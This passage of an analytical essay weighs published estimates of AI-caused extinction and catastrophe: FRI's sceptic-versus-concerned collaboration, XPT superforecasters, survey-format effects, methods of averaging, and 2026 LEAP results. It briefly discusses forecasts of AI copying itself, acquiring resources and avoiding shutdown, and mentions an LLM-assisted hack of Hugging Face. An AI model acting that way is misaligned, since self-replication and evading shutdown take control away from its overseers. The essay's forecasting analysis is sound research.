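The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1 percent in the XPT and had given good reasons for their forecasts. FRI chose the worried group, which it called "concerned", from AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023,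 participants made forecasts, argued on an online forum, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The table gives the median answers. "Severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

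| Outcome | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

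The two groups' estimates are closer when the question allows for survivors, but they still differ widely. At the end of the project, the worried group's median estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe and 32 times the sceptics' for the deaths of more than 60 percent of humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

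The disagreement about timing came to about four centuries: the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant in 2045. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The worried group placed nearly all of the risk of severe harm before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the centuries. (The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40 percent, although their overall figure was 30, which is another case of medians failing to combine.)

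Some of the agreement between the sceptics and the worried group comes from counting outcomes less drastic than extinction. The sceptics gave a 4 percent chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in wellbeing by 2100, twice the worried group's estimate. A decade in which most people are miserable would be terrible, but people could recover from it, unlike extinction.

Losing control to AI is harder to classify. Some participants didn't think it would necessarily be bad for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. One worried participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe partly because they had come to consider an AI takeover more likely than an outcome that met the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) definition. In its online summary of the project, FRI admits that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which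 futures are good or bad.

The two groups' estimates converged only slightly, and little of that was due to argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups largely understood each other, though a reader of the online summary noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried side left out its first argument, that survival would require many things to go right.

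The question that did most to narrow the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at 1 percent, while the worried group put it at 25 percent. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. But most of the expected narrowing came from the worried group, who would become a little less worried if 2030 passed without such a finding.

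### The objection from selection

The collaboration has an obvious weakness as evidence about how low a reasonable estimate can be, because FRI chose the sceptics for their low estimates. Their 0.12 percent is therefore not independent confirmation that the risk is small, and it would be a mistake to replace the XPT superforecasters' 0.38 percent with it. The superforecasters' figure is more than three times as high, although it covers only extinction, a narrower outcome. The two figures would be inconsistent if the same people had given both, but most of the 88 superforecasters were not in the later study. The worried group's 20 percent has the opposite problem, because FRI chose that group for its high estimates.

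The cut-off of 1 percent was not extreme, since more than half of the XPT's superforecasters fell below it. But FRI then chose only 11 people. One sceptic began at one in a billion, about the level a critic would need to defeat the argument from low estimates. By the end, the estimates ranged from one in a million to 2 percent. Neither one person's early guess nor a median that depends so heavily on who was invited is a credible group's considered judgement.

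The sceptics' comments about their own numbers are more useful to the argument, because FRI did not choose the sceptics for thinking that small risks matter. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as to a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. These are only a few remarks, but the people who made them were free to call the danger negligible.

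### Which estimate to use

An argument about the loss of all future generations should start from the superforecasters' extinction estimate of 0.38 percent. This estimate excludes permanent dictatorship and every other disaster that more than 5,000 people survive, so it is a cautious figure for existential catastrophe. Someone who mainly fears an AI takeover with survivors can use it as a minimum for the total risk, but cannot get an estimate of the risk of such a takeover from the XPT.

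The catastrophe figure of 2.13 percent, or about 1 in 47, better suits an argument about people alive today. Its relevance doesn't depend on how much future people matter or on whether an isolated tribe survives. Safety regulators normally worry about deaths, and 800 million deaths would matter to them even if humanity recovered completely.

The 30 percent figure for severe harm over a thousand years should not be used to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, because it would replace the question of extinction this century with one about a mixture of outcomes, some of them reversible, over a period far longer than anyone's forecasting record. The 0.12 percent figure can serve as a test of the argument. If a threshold for ignoring risks would exclude 0.12 percent but not 0.38 percent, the argument depends on which sceptics one asks.

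## Estimates below 0.38 percent and the effect of how the question is asked

The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study put the risk at 0.12 percent, below the superforecasters' median, and some of the superforecasters went much lower. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the quartiles. A quarter of the superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 1 percent or more, and another quarter gave numbers too close to zero to read off the chart. Among the AI experts, a quarter put it at 12 percent or more and a quarter at 0.25 percent or less.

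One reader who reanalysed the tournament's data counted 163 forecasts on this question from superforecasters and experts. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Of the rest, about 5 percent were below one in a million, and the lowest was one in 100 billion.

A few participants did give estimates that would defeat the argument from low estimates, but most of the group disagreed with them. A forecast of exactly zero is also hard to defend, because by the rules of probability no evidence could raise it. Some of the six may have been rounding.

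### The best predictors of other forecasters

The forecasts of participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, the task of predicting other participants' forecasts, are a more serious candidate for a lower floor. Hadshar gives median estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 for the top fifth of each group. The median was 0.088 percent, or about 1 in 1,100, for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24 percent for the five AI experts.

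If people who are good at this task are also good at forecasting the year 2100, then 0.088 percent is a better floor than 0.38 percent. The experts' result gives reason to doubt this, because part of the task was to predict the superforecasters' forecasts, which is easy for an expert who already thinks like a superforecaster. High-scoring experts would therefore tend to have low estimates even if they knew no more about AI than other experts. Superforecasters who know each other well have a similar advantage, but this doesn't explain why the top-scoring superforecasters gave estimates less than a quarter of their group's median.

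The top 16 differed less from the whole group of superforecasters about catastrophe than about extinction. They put catastrophe at 1.82 percent, against 2.13 percent for the whole group. Taken at face value, the medians imply that the top 16 expected about 1 in 21 AI catastrophes to end in extinction, whereas the whole group expected about 1 in 6. The two groups therefore differed mainly about whether anybody would survive, and the choice between their estimates matters little for an argument about people alive today.

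There is also little sign that better forecasters worry less in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. It also found that the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which is some reason to prefer the median of 88 people to the median of 16.

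### Reasons for a lower number

Forecasters with low estimates often doubted several steps in the argument for AI catastrophe. In the team summaries that Hadshar collects, they argued that AGI may need a breakthrough that larger models won't supply, and that enthusiasts have announced AGI too early before. They also argued that if AGI does arrive, people may refuse to let it run critical systems, and the world's armed forces could attack it while it was still trying to get control of mines and chip factories. One team asked why an AI would fight over the Earth when space has far more resources.

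If a catastrophe requires four independent steps, each with a 20 percent chance, its probability is 0.16 percent. But the steps probably aren't independent, because an AI far more capable than people expect would make several of them more likely at once.

*Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor, 2020) disputes Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. Hadshar's table lists Fodor's own figure for AI as 0.0005 percent by 2120, or 1 in 200,000, which would be by far the lowest published estimate in the table. That figure may be a mistake. The earlier forecasts that FRI showed to participants included one of 0.05 percent, which is 0.0005 as a decimal. If that was Fodor's estimate and somebody added a percent sign to the decimal, the real figure is 1 in 2,000.

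Another way to get an estimate is to ask how often similar things have ended in disaster. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried this with several reference classes, meaning sets of past events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong. The answer depends heavily on the class:

- **Other alleged threats to human existence**, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioterrorism, give an average of about 0.005 percent over fifty years, or 1 in 19,000.
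- **The arrival of a much more intelligent species** gives an average of 6.7 percent, because many large animals went extinct soon after humans reached them.
- **Earlier inventions that looked threatening** give an average of 3.9 percent, although none of them caused human extinction.

The last figure comes from Freitas-Groff's statistical rule, which starts from a standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). This prior treats the unknown extinction rate as if there had already been half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* inventions with no extinction, the estimated rate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). A hundred frightening inventions would still give about 0.5 percent, and an estimate of one in a million would require half a million inventions. The method cannot produce a very low estimate from a short list, so its result is poor evidence against the view that the risk is tiny.

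The asteroid class has the opposite weakness. Asteroids don't plan, and Freitas-Groff notes that an AI with goals may be more dangerous than an accident. But asteroids certainly exist, whereas superhuman AI is more speculative. He combines the classes in different ways and gets chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the work rough and full of judgement calls, but concludes that the risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging.

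The table sets the low figures side by side. The events and deadlines differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Estimate | Event | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 260 |
| Sceptics in the 2023 study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 1 in 830 |
| Top fifth of superforecasters at reciprocal scoring | Extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 1 in 1,100 |
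| Fodor, if the table has a slip | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Freitas-Groff, lowest combination | Extinction by 2070 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fodor, as printed | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.0005% | 1 in 200,000 |

The superforecasters' median is therefore not the lowest estimate worth considering. A probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is easier to defend as a floor, though Freitas-Groff's figure covers 30 fewer years than the XPT's. All of these probabilities are still far higher than the one Pascal gave his mugger.

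### A survey with two very different answers

FRI asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates were 5 percent for all causes and 2 percent for AI, both higher than the superforecasters' medians.

In a follow-up, FRI asked respondents from the same sample to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". It first gave them ten examples of probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), that a person dies from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

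| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X" | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

If 1 in 30 million were a credible estimate, the floor would be more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent. It would still be over 300 million times the mugger's odds, but many more rules for ignoring small probabilities would exclude it than would exclude 0.38 percent.

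Readers of FRI's results proposed two explanations. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People who have just read about lightning and future presidents may judge the probability of extinction against those examples. The other is that the two formats suggest different scales. People mostly use percentages for things like elections, where the answer lies between 5 and 95, and "1 in X" for lotteries. As a result, 0.1 percent may seem low and "1 in 1,000" high, even though they are equal.

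FRI changed the examples and the scale together, so its survey can't separate their effects. One reader suggested separating them by showing one group the rare examples written as percentages and another group "1 in X" odds for common things, such as a die landing on five.

The "1 in X" format does not make answers more accurate, and there is good reason to think that these were too low. The superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone, the danger with the most historical evidence, at 0.0043 percent, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million was for extinction from all causes, including natural ones, yet it is about 650 times lower. The survey seems to show that most people have no stable number in mind for extinction, and that their answer depends on how the question is asked.

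It matters more whether the question format also affected the superforecasters, who answered in percentages too. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimate a thousandfold, the effect would be far smaller than it was for the public, but the floor would still fall to 1 in 260,000.

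The superforecasters' other answers are some evidence against an effect that large. They put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, so answering in percentages didn't stop them from giving a one-in-a-million estimate when they believed it. They might still have started near 1 percent for the more distant date and adjusted too little. Taking the median wouldn't correct this, because it removes the influence of a few odd answers but not an error that most people share.

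FRI could give superforecasters and experts both question formats to measure how much of the 0.38 percent estimate is due to asking for a percentage. Its post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for further research, and the FRI employee said that a project was under way. It is unclear whether FRI has since repeated the comparison with trained forecasters.

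### Earlier forecasts and careless answers

The tournament's background material on AI also supplied anchors by listing seven earlier estimates. By one reader's account, they were 5 percent (four times), 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05 percent. The reader suspected that the experts, whose final median was 3 percent, had been reluctant to stray far from 5 percent.

Participants remember the influence of these numbers differently. One, whose own estimate was 22 percent, thought that others had treated Ord's 10 percent as the most alarming respectable answer and didn't want to look crazier than that. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had borrowed the method of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who broke the danger into a chain of conditions and multiplied their probabilities. Hadshar gives the first four:

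0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14 percent.

That figure is Carlsmith's estimate of the probability that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will have a large impact by 2070, for example by doing over a trillion dollars of damage. After adding further conditions, he estimated a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe. The participant suspected that multi-step models like this one tend to produce numbers around 5 percent whatever the subject, because people who can't picture a step clearly give it a probability near 50 percent. For example, multiplying six steps at 60 percent each gives 4.7 percent.

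Six of the seven earlier estimates were, or could have been, well above the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent. If these anchors influenced the superforecasters, they probably raised that median. A forecaster who never saw the list might have given a lower estimate.

Some participants' accounts raise the separate worry that not everybody was trying. One remembers somebody who forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Another says a member of his group thought existential catastrophe impossible unless God decided to end the world, and that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. The same participant says FRI seems to have counted him as a superforecaster, though he doesn't consider himself one. A participant who dropped out complained that answering so many questions about extinction felt like being pushed to take it seriously.

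These are unverified recollections posted online, and a median can change little even when a fair number of answers are bad. Removing the six superforecasters who wrote zero would move the median up only three places in the ordered list of forecasts. The complaints matter more for the claim that months of careful thought went into each number, which was evidently untrue for some participants.

### The case against using such numbers in policy

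Narayanan and Kapoor would say that none of these estimates has a proper basis, so there is little point in arguing over which is the floor. They contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate roughly how much energy it would take to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. For AI, there are no small extinctions to count and no theory to extrapolate with. They consider animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as possible precedents, but reject both as uninformative about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Freitas-Groff's results partly support their view, since his lowest and highest answers differ by a factor of more than 1,600.

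Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research, or to companies using the forecasts. But a government that restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, deprives some people of benefits and owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal principle that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster's guess of 1 percent would not satisfy the people affected, even if the forecaster had a good record. They argue that governments should instead choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

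They also think the guesses are probably too high. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while overstating a rare danger brings almost no penalty. A forecaster who is unsure of the right number therefore does best to choose from the upper part of the range. This is less true of the Brier score, where the expected penalty for an error is the square of the distance from the true probability. If the truth is 1 percent, someone who says 0 loses as much as someone who says 2 percent, and both penalties are tiny.

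Other critics fear that forecasting understates rare disasters. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a paper about training AI systems to forecast, accepts that forecasting works for events with a probability of roughly 5 to 95 percent but doubts that it suits rare, extreme ones. It says that the usual scores penalise forecasters too little for ignoring such events, and warns that decision-makers may hear "3 percent" as "it won't happen". Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, also argue that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks. They object that a yes-or-no question about whether losses will pass some limit leaves out how far past it they might go, and that a small error in the probability can correspond to a huge error in the expected loss. This applies to the XPT's catastrophe question, where the toll could be anything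 from a tenth of humanity upwards, but matters less for extinction, where the number of deaths can't get any larger.

So the critics agree that a good forecasting record doesn't show that an estimate of extinction risk is accurate, but they disagree about whether the estimates are likely to be too high or too low. That supports the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, made by one of their readers, that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor make their own claim about the chances of unprecedented events when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The reader asked whether policies that should be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible shouldn't also be worthwhile when it is high.

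 Even so, a government that wants to restrict people still needs reasons it can explain to them.

### Averaging a low estimate with a higher one

Someone who can't decide which estimate to trust can average them. Suppose a person gives 90 percent of her trust to the public's 1 in 30 million and only 10 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Her overall probability of AI extinction is then

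0.9 × (1/30,000,000) + 0.1 × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00038,

or about 1 in 2,600. The low estimate contributes almost nothing to the total. Replacing it with 1 in 15 million, or even with zero, gives the same answer. At 1 percent trust in the superforecasters, the result is about 1 in 26,000.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* that when someone argues a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much larger than the probability they estimate. In that case, most of the remaining risk lies in the possibility that the argument is wrong.

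The calculation is only as reliable as the weights it starts from. If every proposed number automatically gets a 10 percent weight, Pascal's mugger can claim that his magic is 50 percent likely to work, and Pascal must put the chance at 5 percent or more. The higher estimate should get weight only because of the evidence for it or the care that went into it. A flaw in the low estimate isn't enough, since the true risk could be even lower. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the weight is also a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

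The kind of average matters too. The sum above is right if each estimate might be the correct probability and the person is unsure which. If she instead regards both as noisy readings of one underlying number, she might average their logarithms, which gives a weighted geometric mean:

(1/30,000,000)^0.9 × 0.0038^0.1 ≈ 1 in 9 million.

That is about 3,600 times lower, from the same two estimates and the same trust in them. This way of averaging also has a drawback, which is that a single forecast of zero makes the whole average zero.

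Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His own best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 percent, but he prefers to show the whole range of possibilities. In the example above, the average of 1 in 2,600 doesn't show that the person thinks the low estimate is 90 percent likely to be right. The average is still the appropriate number for an expected-value calculation, as long as she can't find out which estimate is right before she has to act.

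With that way of averaging, a person can reach a probability below one in a million only by giving the superforecasters' estimate a weight of less than about 1 in 3,800. Doubts about percentages, anchors and careless participants are good reasons to give it less weight, but justifying a weight that small would take a much more specific argument.

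## How the forecasts have held up since 2022

XPT participants made their last revisions on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody can check their forecasts for 2100 yet, but some short-run questions have now resolved, which gives some evidence about how far to trust the superforecasters. FRI has also asked new groups similar questions, most recently in early summer 2026.

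### The questions with known answers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published an accuracy study in September 2025 that covered 38 resolved questions about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. FRI counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, apparently because it treats each deadline as a separate question. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

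| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

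Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. They had some warning that this could happen. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 forum post, an earlier set of forecasters had already done poorly by mid-2022, with the true results far into the upper tail of their predictions. Some XPT teams did argue, in the summaries Hadshar collects, that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

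A low probability for something that then happens isn't always a mistake, because a good forecaster who gives 10 percent to ten unrelated events should expect one of them to occur. But here all four did. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would have made the combination very unlikely:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000.

The same calculation for the experts gives 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent. But the same general progress in AI produced all of them. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by perhaps between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, the range of the ratios in the table.

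The Olympiad result probably deserves less weight than the others. FRI had asked what year an AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. If no AI had won by then, people who expected a long wait would not yet have received credit. One reader of the tournament's results pointed out that, in general, forecasts of slow progress tend to be proven wrong sooner than forecasts of fast progress. Without the Olympiad, the averages are 12.2 and 30 percent, and the experts are still ahead by a factor of about 2.5.

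On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their more accurate AI forecasts do not prove deeper understanding.

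Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both groups did far better than the educated members of the public FRI also surveyed, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecast did better than individuals did, and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. FRI explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes the study hard to use as a test of judgement about extinction, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right every year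 until extinction happened.

### From benchmarks to extinction

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that they also underestimated the danger from AI. Many of those with low estimates had argued that AGI needed a breakthrough that might not come for a long time, and fast progress weakens that argument.

The forecasts' record since 2022 doesn't establish how much to correct the extinction estimate. A forecaster who gave 9.7 percent to something that happened was not necessarily wrong by a factor of ten, so the record doesn't justify multiplying the 0.38 percent estimate by ten. Extinction also requires much more than capable AI. The system would have to be dangerous, people would have to fail to stop it, and almost everyone would have to die. None of the 38 questions tested forecasters' beliefs about those conditions.

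FRI looked for a more direct connection by sorting participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and comparing the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This gives no reason to raise or lower the floor by replacing the superforecasters' figure with that of the most accurate participants, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters' figure is right either. With only 38 questions and scores so close together, FRI might well have missed a real connection.

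Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect accuracy on such questions to show much about the reliability of extinction forecasts. In October 2026 they republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction arguing that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to inferring extinction risk from AI progress, but not to forecasting AI in general. Narayanan advises the expert panel that FRI now runs on AI and considers it extremely valuable.

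The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. Even if the experts proved clearly more accurate on this question, the result would mainly show how well each group predicted the timing of AGI.

### Estimates that assume AGI

After the tournament, FRI asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It also asked about "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output exceeds the previous record by more than 15 percent. Hadshar reports these medians:

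| Estimate | Superforecasters (78 people) | Domain experts (21 to 23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

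The rows are not strictly comparable, because only the first is limited to extinction caused by AI. Taken literally, the superforecasters' 1 percent given AGI and their 1 percent for all causes in the tournament imply that AGI makes no difference to the risk of human extinction. The superforecasters are very unlikely to have meant that, because they considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. The mismatch probably comes from combining medians from different groups, and from people rounding to 1 percent.

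The 2100 deadline leaves out much of the risk that the superforecasters saw. Given AGI by 2070, they placed two-thirds of the risk by 2200 in the twenty-second century, compared with only one-seventh for the experts. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 project also spread their estimates of harm over centuries, so a low number for 2100 may partly reflect a belief that things happen slowly.

### An illustrative update

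These conditional estimates make it possible to ask what would happen to the superforecasters' figure if AGI came sooner than they expected. The tool is the law of total probability, which splits an event's probability according to whether some condition holds:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI),

where "AGI" means AGI by 2070. The numbers below are an illustration and not a forecast anyone has made.

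Suppose first that AI causes extinction only if AGI arrives by 2070, so the second term is zero, and that AI accounts for all of the 1 percent in the survey. The superforecasters' 0.225 percent then implies that they gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 22.5 percent, because 22.5 percent of 1 percent is 0.225 percent.

A more recent forecast of when AGI will arrive comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 with more than 300 experts (including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a survey held in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they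 do agree, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen before 2039, 50 percent before 2050 and 75 percent before 2065.

The chance of AGI by 2065 is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent. Spreading the remaining quarter evenly over the years to 2100 brings the figure for 2070 to about 63 percent, and the updated estimate is

0.63 × 1 percent = 0.63 percent, or about 1 in 160.

That is nearly three times the initial 0.225 percent. Allowing for some AI risk even if AGI does not arrive by 2070 barely changes the total. If that risk were 0.1 percent, the total would rise to 0.67 percent.

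The assumption that AI accounts for all of the 1 percent matters much more. The table shows the effect of attributing part of it to other causes. The middle row subtracts the superforecasters' separate estimates for nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes. The bottom row subtracts the difference between their 1 percent for all causes and their 0.38 percent for AI.

| Extinction risk from other causes | AI risk if AGI arrives by 2070 | Updated AI risk |
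|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.63% (1 in 160) |
| 0.09% | 0.91% | 0.57% (1 in 170) |
| 0.62% | 0.38% | 0.24% (1 in 420) |

On the least favourable reading, then, the update leaves the estimate about where it began. The risk estimates also come from the superforecasters and the dates from LEAP's experts, and the product of the two groups' medians has no exact meaning. The two surveys also defined AGI differently. LEAP's version has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is an easier standard than full substitution for human labour, so 63 percent is probably too high for the kind of AGI the superforecasters had in mind.

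The sceptics in the 2023 project provide a check on the whole exercise, and it comes out badly for large updates. They expected powerful AI by 2100 with 90 percent confidence, yet put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 0.12 percent. Even if the whole of that 0.12 percent depended on such AI, the chance of catastrophe given its arrival would be

0.12 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13 percent.

News that AGI is likely this century changes almost nothing for these sceptics, because they already expected it. Some of them thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that progress in many AI capabilities would do little to change either side's mind. The sceptics said a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would change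 theirs.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mentions a recent hack, carried out with large language models, of the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A sceptic might count the hack as a step towards demonstrating that AI can survive on its own outside the laboratory, but it would not by itself satisfy the 2023 project's question about that ability.

### What LEAP's experts thought in 2026

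Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP directly about the probability of AI catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, relative to the population at the start of that period. The wording is close to the XPT's, but FRI asked for separate answers under different scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* highlights the experts' medians, which appear below next to the XPT's.

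| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's experts gave AI catastrophe by 2100 about the same probability in the slow scenario as the XPT superforecasters had given it with no scenario specified. Even in the rapid scenario, their estimate was slightly lower than that of the XPT's AI experts. In written comments, panelists on both sides agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether deaths would ever reach a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

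Neither scenario is directly comparable to the XPT figures, which were not conditional on the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates from the same survey as 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The 2050 estimate is less than half the XPT AI experts' figure for that date but nearly three times the superforecasters'.

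A rough overall figure for 2100 follows from the other two dates. If the world were certain to follow one of the two scenarios, an overall 2 percent by 2050 would require a weight of one-quarter on rapid progress, since

0.25 × 5 percent + 0.75 × 1 percent = 2 percent.

The figures for 2030 imply nearly the same weight, 24 percent. Giving the higher estimate for 2100 a weight of one-quarter yields 0.25 × 10 percent + 0.75 × 2 percent = 4 percent. This calculation ignores FRI's middle scenario and treats medians as one person's beliefs, but it suggests a probability roughly twice the superforecasters' 2.13 percent and a third of the XPT experts' 12 percent.

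The change in the estimates since 2022 may come entirely from whom FRI asked, so it doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The XPT's estimate came from about 30 AI specialists who had volunteered for a long tournament on existential risk, whereas LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers. Still, the comparison weakens the suspicion that only people who had already devoted themselves to the subject are concerned about AI catastrophe.

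The XPT superforecasters' medians imply that about 18 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. If that share is right, the 4 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a 0.7 percent chance of extinction. That is close to the 0.63 percent from the illustrative update, but the calculation rests on so many assumptions that the agreement may be luck.

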